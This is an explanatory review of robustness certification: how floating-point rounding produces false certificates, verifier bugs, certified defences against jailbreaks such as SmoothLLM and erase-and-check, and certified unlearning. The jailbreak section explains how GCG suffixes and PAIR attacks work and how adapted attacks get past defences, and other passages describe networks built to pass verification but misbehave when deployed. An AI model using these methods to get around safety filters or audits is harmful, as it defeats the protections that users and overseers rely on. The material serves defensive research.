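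*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists extensions of smoothing to some of these cases, such as other norms and geometric transformations. But each extension has its own theorem and conditions, and an L2 certificate doesn't automatically protect against the changes the others cover. Certificates for language models also make assumptions about how an attacker may change a prompt.

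Defenders of certification can reply that partial protection is still useful, since a certificate rules out every attack within its radius. No defence without a proof can do this. Adversarial training, for instance, searches for the worst change to each training image, but the search is approximate, so a stronger attack may find a worse one.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security without making it complete, but they object that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards. That is a reason to state the norm and the radius plainly rather than give up the proof. This defense of certificates is strongest where something outside the model limits the attacker to small changes in the certified norm. Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign faces no such limit, so for that attack the company still has to rely on testing or on a certificate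 designed for patches.

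## Does the running program match the certified model?

The proofs behind robustness certificates use real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. It can store 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but nothing in between, so a computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ rounds the result back down to 2⁵³. The order of the steps then changes the answer:

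(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Unlike addition of real numbers, floating-point addition isn't associative, so regrouping the terms can change the sum. A neural network may add up thousands of products for each entry of a layer, and graphics processors split these sums among many parallel units. The grouping can differ between chips and software versions, and sometimes between two runs on the same chip, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same input.

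Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can affect a certificate in two places, the certifier's calculation of the radius and the network's calculation of its scores. A certifier that works with exact fractions avoids rounding in the radius but not in the scores.

### Rounding in the radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, began with linear classifiers, which predict one of two classes from the sign of w·x + b. The certified radius is the distance from an input x to the decision boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. In exact arithmetic, no change smaller than this radius can alter the prediction, but a computer may round the radius up and certify too large a distance. Jin and colleagues moved each input towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried many neighbouring floating-point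 values. For one handwritten digit, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, but a change of size 333.6087764918924 altered the prediction.

The success rates below come from two tests. The lenient test measures the size of the change with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which may round it down. The strict test uses a guaranteed upper limit on the true size. Every rate should be zero if the certificates are correct.

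| Certified model | Success, lenient test | Success, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits, highest of 45 | 23.2% | 0.16% |
| Neural network with 100 hidden nodes | 15.8% | not tested |
| Neural network with one hidden node | 2.6% | not tested |

The first rate levels off at 50% because rounding is about as likely to raise the computed radius as to lower it. For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues found a change to each image that altered the prediction, then ran a verifier on a radius of exactly that size. With the larger network, the verifier wrongly certified that radius for 1,531 of 9,671 images.

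An attacker gains little from an error in the thirteenth decimal place, but the error has no fixed limit and reached about 1,000 with extreme weights and inputs. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius therefore doesn't restore the proof.

The same attack succeeded against randomized smoothing on up to 21.1% of images when the vote used 100 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies and the same noise, the rate was 4.8%. More copies reduce sampling error but not rounding error, so sampling error probably explains much of the higher rate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how the two errors interact.

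They propose interval arithmetic as a remedy. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and reports the lower bound of the radius. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success to zero in both tests. They left applying it to other verifiers and models to later work.

### Rounding in the noise

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate the guarantee, provided the network behaves the same way in certification and in use. Rounding can invalidate it one step earlier, when the program adds noise to the input.

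Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exploits this step and takes a single number as input. When a computer adds noise to a number, rounding leaves a trace in the last digits, and the classifier checks whether that trace is compatible with a starting value of 210/255. Nearly all noisy copies of 210/255 pass the check, compared with about 46% of noisy copies of 0. With noise of 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is inside that radius at a distance of 0.82.

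The proof assumes that noise around one input can land on the same points as noise around a neighbouring input. In floating-point arithmetic, some points can be reached from one input but not the other. The effect is small for a single entry but grows with the number of entries. Voráček and Hein show how to pick a neighbour of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph that differs from it by at most 2/255 in any entry, yet a noisy copy of the photograph has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of that neighbour. The vote around the photograph then carries almost no information about the vote around the neighbour.

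A randomized smoothing certificate also depends on two assumptions that users rarely state. The noisy copies of the input must be independent draws from an exact normal distribution, which standard software only approximates. The base classifier's answer must not depend on earlier inputs, since a program could give one answer during certification and another after a million calls.

Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images. They built a classifier that sorted 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of classes with perfect certified accuracy at a radius of 3, although every photograph had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to get false certificates on a test set it knew in advance.

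The sound procedure rounds every noisy pixel to a fixed grid with the same spacing as ordinary pixel values. It draws these rounded values directly, using random whole numbers and probabilities computed to as many digits as necessary, rather than adding noise to the image in floating-point arithmetic. In the first example, it certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

If the program reuses the same noise for every image, the procedure adds almost no time. Certifying a CIFAR-10 photograph took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. With fresh noise for each photograph it took 31.7 seconds, and for ImageNet the time rose from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Each certificate remains valid when the noise is reused, but the certificates no longer fail independently, so one unlucky draw can make many of them fail at once.

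On ordinary classifiers, the old and new procedures certified nearly the same share of photographs at every radius. Voráček and Hein found no false certificate that arose by accident.

### Who supplies the random numbers?

The sound procedure still assumes a fair coin. Computers usually imitate one with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked smoothing by changing only this program. They first replaced the normal distribution with a different one, which distorted the certificates but was relatively easy to detect. They then altered one bit in every 64 in the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. This overstated or understated robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended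 by NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings.

The attack requires control of part of the software the certifier relies on, so it isn't evidence that ordinary generators produce false certificates. But a company that downloads its numerical libraries usually has no independent check on them, and a general test of randomness wouldn't have revealed this change. Certificates computed from a network's weights avoid the problem because they don't use random numbers.

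### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a sound verifier's proofs must hold for the deployed network, meaning the network together with the environment that runs it, including the precision and order of floating-point operations. The environment may vary at random, so a deployed network can have several possible outputs for one input.

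They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself uses floating-point numbers. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants, the usual ways of achieving theoretical soundness, don't guarantee practical soundness. For example, a verifier that computes the sum from the start of this section as (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 makes no rounding error and gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for exact arithmetic. But a deployed network that adds 1 to 2⁵³ before subtracting outputs 0, which lies outside the interval.

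If the verifier had followed the network's order of operations, it would have rounded 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and up to 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ gives an interval from 0 to 2, which contains the network's output. This works in general when the verifier uses the same order and precision as the network, because at every step the network's rounded result lies between the result rounded down and the result rounded up. If only the order matches, the interval can miss the output. For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1 in a 64-bit verifier but 0 in a 32-bit network, because the 32-bit format keeps only 24 binary digits.

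If nobody knows the order, the bounds must cover all of them. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a layer may add thousands. A verifier can avoid listing them by using a general limit on the rounding error. For n numbers in the 64-bit format, that limit is about

(n − 1) · 2⁻⁵³ · (sum of the absolute values)

whatever the order. For the three numbers in the example it is about 4, so the interval runs from roughly −3 to 5. That is valid but wide, and wide intervals grow from layer to layer until they certify nothing. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

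Tests of several well-known verifiers used networks built to detect features of the environment they run in, such as the order or precision of the arithmetic, and to change their behavior in response. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable. A dishonest supplier could therefore submit a network that passes verification but misbehaves when a customer runs it.

Szász and colleagues also dispute a soundness claim that they attribute to the manual of ERAN, an established verifier. Murray still describes ERAN as sound for floating-point execution. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as sound, since Murray assumes a standard model of rounding, while Szász and colleagues require bounds that hold in any environment where the network runs.

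### What happens to ordinary networks?

These deliberately built networks show that false certificates are possible, but not how often they occur by accident. Murray tested both cases with a certifier that uses Lipschitz bounds. Murray and others had already formally verified it, and it computes with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

Murray first looked for false certificates at any radius in three ordinary 32-bit networks. A search near the decision boundaries found 30 for each network, all at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search through the certified test images found none at the radii that researchers normally use for these networks. The certificates at those radii had enough slack to cover the rounding errors, although the certifier never checked this.

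Murray then altered the weights so that the networks add a very large constant to every value in one layer and subtract its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two steps nearly cancel, and the certifier's Lipschitz bound doesn't change. In floating-point arithmetic, adding the constant destroys digits that the subtraction can't restore, as in the example with 2⁵³.

| | MNIST (digits) | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
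|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| False certificates found, original network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False certificates found, altered network | 24 | 204 | 370 |
| Share of certified images, altered network | 0.25% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate and the original was 98.40% accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't expose the change. The counts are minimums because the search could have missed some cases.

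For an honest developer using 32-bit numbers, then, accidental rounding looks like a minor risk at normal radii. The risk is greater with shorter formats. When Murray ran the original networks with 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared near the boundaries at radii of up to about 0.009, roughly the size of the change from shifting five entries of an image by one brightness level each. Many chips are now designed to use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers because they are faster.

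### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to difficult problems. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct, or a counterexample may exist but be hard to find. At the 2023 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

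Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a way to catch such errors. They trained 26 small networks with 206 counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these 206 instances must contain a bug. They found bugs in three of the four verifiers they tested: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

The first two verifiers failed for the same reason. Both rely on a library that calculates bounds through average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of an image with its average. The library's calculation was correct only if neighbouring windows didn't overlap. When they did, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. On one network, both verifiers reported proofs of all nine properties that Zhou and colleagues knew to be false. Agreement between the two tools would not have given an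 auditor independent confirmation, because the error was in code they shared. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

The competition adopted a version of this test in 2025. Every problem in the test has a counterexample, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) treats any reported proof as a likely sign of a bug.

Failure counts varied widely between tools in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, count wrong answers together with claimed counterexamples that a tool failed to supply. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such failure and solved 3,164 problems. NeuralSAT had 94 failures and nnenum 58. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955, but it received no credit for any counterexample, so many of these were probably missing counterexamples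 rather than false proofs. Five of the 13 tools had no recorded failures, but they may still have produced false proofs, because the organisers can identify one only if some tool finds a counterexample.

Rounding also complicates the scoring. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the outcome of a borderline case can still depend on numerical details.

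They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would expose errors like the one in the pooling library. But a proof about the network in exact arithmetic would not account for rounding in the deployed network. Murray used that rounding to obtain false certificates from a formally verified certifier.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to add an allowance for rounding to the certificate. Murray's version requires the gap between the highest score and each other score to exceed

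(Lipschitz bound × radius) + (largest possible effect of rounding)

where the second term covers every input within the radius. The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It cost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, and measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of those. But the method has so far been implemented only for simple, fully connected networks. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, while the program that issues the certificates is a separate, unverified implementation in Python.

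Fixed-point arithmetic, one of the remedies that Szász and colleagues discuss, stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits in the available digits. However, the numbers are spaced further apart and cover a narrower range, which can reduce accuracy. The developer also has to verify the converted network, because a certificate for the floating-point original doesn't apply to it. Voráček and Hein note that an existing method for smoothing with whole numbers doesn't cover some modern designs, such as transformers.

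A developer who wants to keep floating-point numbers can pin the execution environment by fixing the chip, the software versions and the order of operations. A verifier that follows the same order and precision can use ordinary interval arithmetic. Pinning sacrifices some speed because the processor can no longer reorder operations to run faster, and the developer must repeat the verification after any update that changes the arithmetic. The developer also needs to know the order of operations, which makers of numerical libraries often don't publish. The guarantee no longer applies if a customer runs the certified network on different hardware.

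The most direct remedy is to verify the program that runs. Software verifiers can account for rounding because they analyse code instead of an idealised network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rounding effect they can catch. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use between layers, never decreases as x increases. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 when x is 15 and a slightly smaller number when x is about 15.000003.

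Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code written in C, the largest with about 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong answer in 3%, and no verdict in the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Even a correct verdict on the C code might not hold for the deployed binary, the machine instructions compiled from that code, because some compiler settings allow the compiler to reorder the arithmetic. Verifying the binary is therefore not yet practical for large networks, and developers have to rely on rounding allowances, fixed-point numbers or a pinned environment.

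## What do certificates against jailbreaks assume?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. A certificate for an image classifier covers every change within its radius, however the attacker found it. SmoothLLM was one of the first jailbreak defences to come with a proof, but that proof assumes that attacks stop working once a few of their characters change. Two years later, other researchers measured how often such changes stop an attack.

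### Random typos and a vote

Many jailbreaks consist of a forbidden request followed by a string of characters called a suffix. A program called GCG finds suffixes automatically, and most of them look like gibberish. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes to these suffixes usually make them fail. GCG's attacks succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two openly available models. Randomly replacing 10% of each suffix's characters reduced both rates to below 1%.

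SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, replaces randomly chosen characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. A judge program then checks which answers comply with a forbidden request. If more than half do, SmoothLLM returns one of those answers, and otherwise it returns one of the others. It changes characters throughout the prompt because it can't detect whether there is an adversarial suffix or where one begins.

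The typos also make ordinary questions harder to understand. With 5% of the characters changed in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### The k-unstable condition

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters differ from the original, and works whenever fewer do. They describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption, and it reduces the defence to a counting problem.

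Suppose a prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes M characters in each copy. Let X be the number of changes that land in the suffix. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a,

P(X = i) = C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

The chance that a single copy fails to jailbreak the model is α = P(X ≥ k), if we ignore the few replacements that happen to match the original character. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies fail to jailbreak the model, which has probability

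Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

If α is well above ½, a handful of copies brings this close to 1. (The first term as Robey and colleagues printed it has M in place of s, which is a slip.)

Read literally, k-instability requires every string that differs from the suffix in at least k places to fail. If a model has two working suffixes of the same length for the same request, and they differ in at least k places, neither is k-unstable. The defence doesn't need a condition this strong, because random typos would almost never turn one working suffix into another.

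### What the measurements showed

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the condition with 500 malicious requests on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate of the attacks didn't drop to zero at any particular k. It fell quickly at first and then levelled off. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted these curves to the success rate after k changes:

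scattered changes: 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

changes in one block: 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

The fitted curves give attack success rates of 2.0% and 9.7% after ten character changes, and the rates stay above 1.3% and 4.3% however many characters change. These floors are estimates, but they are clearly incompatible with a condition under which every attack fails.

The researchers also tested PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to reword the request. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, which makes sense because a few typos don't stop a paragraph from being persuasive.

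They therefore proposed a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k changes in the suffix jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. This condition concerns only the random changes that SmoothLLM makes, so the existence of other working suffixes doesn't violate it. The chance that one copy fails to jailbreak the model is now

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k)

and the formula for the vote stays the same.

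In their example, an organisation wants SmoothLLM to stop at least 95% of GCG-style attacks on Llama 2. The prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and SmoothLLM changes 10% of the prompt, or 24 characters. The organisation accepts ε = 0.05. The curve for scattered changes reaches 5% at k = 5.49, so k is 6. On average, 10 of the 24 changes land in the suffix, and at least 6 do so with probability 0.978. This gives

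α ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.929

With ten copies, the defence fails only if at least six of them jailbreak the model, which has a probability of about 2 in 100,000. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, but two would already give a 99.5% chance of success, because a tie counts as a success. Under the original condition, with ε = 0, the probability of failure with ten copies would be about 2 in 100 million, so the weaker condition makes the calculated risk about a thousand times larger.

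### Does the repair hold?

The (k, ε) condition applies to a single suffix, but the 5% in the example is a success rate averaged over many prompts. Suppose 95% of suffixes always fail after six changes and 5% always work. The average is still 5%, but voting can't stop the suffixes that always work, because every copy succeeds. The defence then fails on 5% of prompts, more than 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts, and adding copies doesn't help.

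The real distribution probably lies somewhere between this extreme and equal fragility, and the fitted curve can't show where. To find out, researchers would have to perturb each prompt many times and report how the rates vary across prompts. The variation also matters because attackers can choose which prompts to reuse and will prefer the ones that work.

A rate measured on known attacks also doesn't limit what a new attack can do. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested SmoothLLM against a stronger relative of GCG, with an attacker who had full knowledge of the defence. On 50 requests, between 32% (for Llama 2) and 38% of attacks got past it, depending on the model. This doesn't directly test the example above, because the settings differed and the judge counted any answer it didn't recognise as a refusal as a successful attack.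 Some of those answers may have been harmless confusion about garbled text. But a rate of 32% is hard to reconcile with 2 in 100,000. The true worst case could be even higher, since Chen and colleagues think the defence's randomness hid many working attacks from their search.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that attackers can't see the random changes or adjust a prompt while SmoothLLM is processing its copies. A company can enforce this assumption by keeping the random choices secret, but it doesn't exclude attackers who know about SmoothLLM and prepare prompts that still work after random changes. The measured ε comes from attacks designed for undefended models, so it is weak evidence about such prompts.

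The evidence on how much this kind of preparation helps is mixed. Robey and colleagues optimised an attack against a simplified imitation of SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, adapted PAIR to the defence, with these success rates against SmoothLLM:

| | Llama 2 | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Vicuna |
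|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PAIR | 6% | 24% | 34% | 52% |
| Adapted PAIR | 8% | 28% | 40% | 60% |

Adaptation added 2 to 8 percentage points. Most of the failures would have happened without it, because PAIR doesn't depend on an exact string of characters.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their condition needs testing on other attacks and models, that the curves may not carry over, and that they studied only 7-billion-parameter models. They also assume that changes to different characters have roughly independent effects, and they tell users to refit the curve for each combination of model and attack. Their formula is correct for a suffix that satisfies the condition. But ε is measured, so I would treat the result as a forecast for attacks like the ones they tested.

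### Certificates without fragile attacks

A defence called erase-and-check makes no assumptions about fragility. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Erase-and-check deletes up to d tokens from the incoming prompt in every permitted way, then runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version as harmful.

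If an attacker added at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure rejects the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. The 100% was measured on 120 test requests, a result compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. The filter runs separately from the model it protects, so the certificate applies equally to a newer model.

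The guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords the request, deleting tokens cannot restore the original, so the proof no longer applies. The certificate also depends on the filter recognising the request in its plain form, so a harmful request of an unfamiliar kind may pass even without an attack.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If they can add up to d tokens only at the end, the procedure needs d extra checks. If they can scatter them anywhere, it must check every combination of up to d deletions. A prompt of 26 tokens with up to 6 deletions has 313,912 versions to check. With the small classifier, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six. GCG's suffixes are often much longer, at about 20 tokens.

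More checks also create more chances to reject a harmless prompt, and the certificate doesn't limit this kind of error. Kumar and colleagues report that the procedure still accepted at least 97% of safe prompts when it deleted tokens only from the end. Lin and colleagues found a much larger drop on an instruction-following test, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2%.

Chen and colleagues certify a filter against replaced tokens, using the same worst-case reasoning as for images. Suppose the defence hides each token with probability 0.9 in every copy of a prompt, and the attacker replaces two tokens. Both are hidden in 81% of copies, so those copies are unchanged. If the filter originally flagged 99% of copies, it must still flag at least 99% − 19% = 80%. This bound holds whichever two tokens are replaced, and with what, but the filter has to flag a harmful request from about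 a tenth of its tokens.

The certified radii are small. A filter based on GPT-4o had an average radius of 2.02 tokens with a related method that replaces tokens at random. A filter based on Llama 3 reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt. Much larger radii may be impossible, because 20 freely chosen tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger.

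### Certificates from 2026

Lin and colleagues call their own defence "guaranteed". It adds typos as SmoothLLM does, then repairs or rewords each copy before the vote. Their theorem says that the vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

½ + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

For ten copies and a target of 95%, the required refusal rate per copy is 0.89, although the exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70. To argue that attacks meet this condition, Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the number of typos. They call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast something can change and can't guarantee a minimum increase. The theorem therefore again assumes that attacks are fragile. In their tests, the best version of the defence let through 12% of ordinary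 PAIR attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 31% of attacks by a newer method.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens as Chen and colleagues do, but their theorem contains an error. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the tokens the attacker changed. Their proof shows that the vote is safe if the leading answer's margin exceeds 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem and the program require only a margin above 1 − 2ρ.

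The difference decides whether the proof certifies anything at the setting Cheng and colleagues recommend, which shows the model 70% of the user's tokens in each copy. Suppose a model refuses every copy unless it sees one particular trigger word. Without the trigger, the vote to refuse is unanimous, so the margin is 1. If the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of copies show it and the vote flips. The published theorem would certify this prompt as safe, because it requires a margin of only 0.4 for one changed token. The condition in the proof requires a margin of 1.4, which is impossible, so the proof certifies no changes at this setting. They report a median radius of 8 tokens. In their measurements of actual attacks, which don't depend on the theorem, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%.

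Conversations are harder to certify because the attacker gets several attempts. If the model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, whatever happened earlier, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. For p = 0.95, this bound falls to about 0.60 after ten turns. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this bound by grouping similar conversation states and bounding the risk within and between groups. They report lower bounds for GPT-4o of 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten.

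These bounds formally cover only attackers who alter up to five characters in each of a set of reference messages. They also require the lowest safety rate across all possible states of a conversation. Liu and colleagues estimate that rate from samples, which can easily miss the worst state.

The reported numbers also conflict with the formulas. For Llama 2 over five turns, the bound from the grouping argument alone is 0.34, and the bound from combining it with a second argument is reported as 0.36. But the combined formula multiplies the first bound by a factor of at most 1, so with the same estimates the result can't be larger. In tests with gradually escalating requests, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations, which is above the reported bound, but the certificate doesn't cover such requests.

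All three 2026 papers tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their measured rates would need checking again on current models. As with repeated turns, the guarantee weakens with each step an agent takes, and agents may take hundreds of steps on a single task. A 99% guarantee per step becomes only 37% over 100 steps, and guaranteeing 90% over those 100 steps would require about 99.9% per step.

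## What does an unlearning certificate prove, and does it hold for neural networks?

An unlearning certificate limits how well an observer can tell a model that has had a record deleted from one trained without it. The company doesn't have to find where the model stores the record, which it usually can't do. The certificate compares probabilities because training and deletion both involve random choices, so the same data can produce many different models.

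### Telling two models apart

Let U be the model after deletion and R a comparison model made from the retain set alone. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

P(U is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(R is in S) + δ

P(R is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(U is in S) + δ

When δ is 0, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely for one model as for the other. A small δ allows rare exceptions.

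To see what ε means in practice, suppose a coin toss decides whether an observer receives U or R, and the observer has to guess which it is. Let a be the chance of a right guess when the model is U, and b the chance when it is R. If the observer guesses "U" whenever the model falls in S, the definition gives a ≤ e^ε(1 − b) + δ and b ≤ e^ε(1 − a) + δ. Adding the two and rearranging gives

(a + b)/2 ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (1 + e^ε)

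The left side is the observer's overall chance of being right. With a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible chance of a right guess | Largest change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 times |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,981 times |

The last column matters when the observer starts with other evidence. An observer might start out believing there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a company trained on a record and later deleted it. That observer could become 75% sure at ε = 8, but no more than 0.3% sure at ε = 1.

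The definition covers only the model after deletion. If an attacker kept a copy of the earlier model, the certificate doesn't limit what they can learn from that copy.

Researchers also disagree about which model to compare the unlearned model with. Guo and colleagues use one retrained in the ordinary way. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) allow comparison with the output of any procedure that doesn't use the forget set, and they mostly apply their own unlearning procedure to a retrained model. Under this looser definition, a company that replaces all its model's weights with zeros achieves ε = δ = 0. The certificate covers only removal, so the company has to measure the model's usefulness separately.

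### Approximate, bound, add noise

Most certified methods use little compute to approximate the retrained model, prove that the approximation is at most some distance Δ from it, and add Gaussian noise in proportion to Δ.

The noise is necessary because a model can be close to the retrained model and still reveal the deleted data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training example affects exactly one weight. If an example was never in the data, its weight is exactly zero. If a deletion method leaves that weight at 0.0001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was in the data.

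The usual rule for the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 4.8 times Δ. Two bell curves that wide, with centres Δ apart, overlap almost completely. An observer who knew both centres would correctly guess which curve a sample came from about 54% of the time, well below the limit of 73.1%.

The noise is added to every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In a network with 20,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, the noise would be about 685 times as long as Δ. A useful certificate for a large model therefore needs a very small Δ.

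### Removing an example from a logistic regression

Guo and colleagues achieve a small Δ for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Training minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. At the minimum w*, the slopes contributed by all the examples cancel out. Removing one example takes away its contribution g, so the remaining slope is −g. If H is the matrix that describes how the slope changes as the weights move (called the Hessian), the step H⁻¹g would bring the slope back to zero if the loss were exactly quadratic:

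w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹g

This is one step of Newton's method. The logistic loss isn't quadratic, so a small slope remains. Its length is at most

4γK² / (λ²(n − 1))

where K limits the slope of the loss on any one example and γ limits how quickly the curvature changes. For logistic regression on inputs of length 1 or less, K = 1 and γ = ¼, so the limit is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 10,001 examples it is 0.01 for λ = 0.1, but 1 for λ = 0.01.

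Guo and colleagues hide the remaining slope by adding a random term b·w to the loss during the original training. If the edited model has a remaining slope u, it is the exact minimum that retraining would have reached with b − u in place of b. If b comes from a bell curve that is wide compared with u, b and b − u are about equally likely, so an observer can't tell which one the company drew.

Leftover slopes add up with each deletion. For noise of standard deviation σ, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the total may reach about σ/4.4 before the company has to retrain. With σ = 1 and a worst-case slope of 0.01 per deletion, that allows 22 deletions. The tighter, data-dependent limit allows several orders of magnitude more deletions. In a test on a million photographs of scenes, a model that could support over 10,000 deletions was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. Each deletion took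 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. In another test, deleting oddly drawn digits used up more of the allowance than deleting typical ones, because the odd digits had more influence on the weights.

The guarantee depends on these conditions:

1. The loss is convex, and the penalty gives it a single minimum.
2. The limits K and γ are true. For logistic regression a company can ensure this by scaling its inputs.
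3. Training reached the minimum. If it stopped slightly short, the calculation needs an extra error term.
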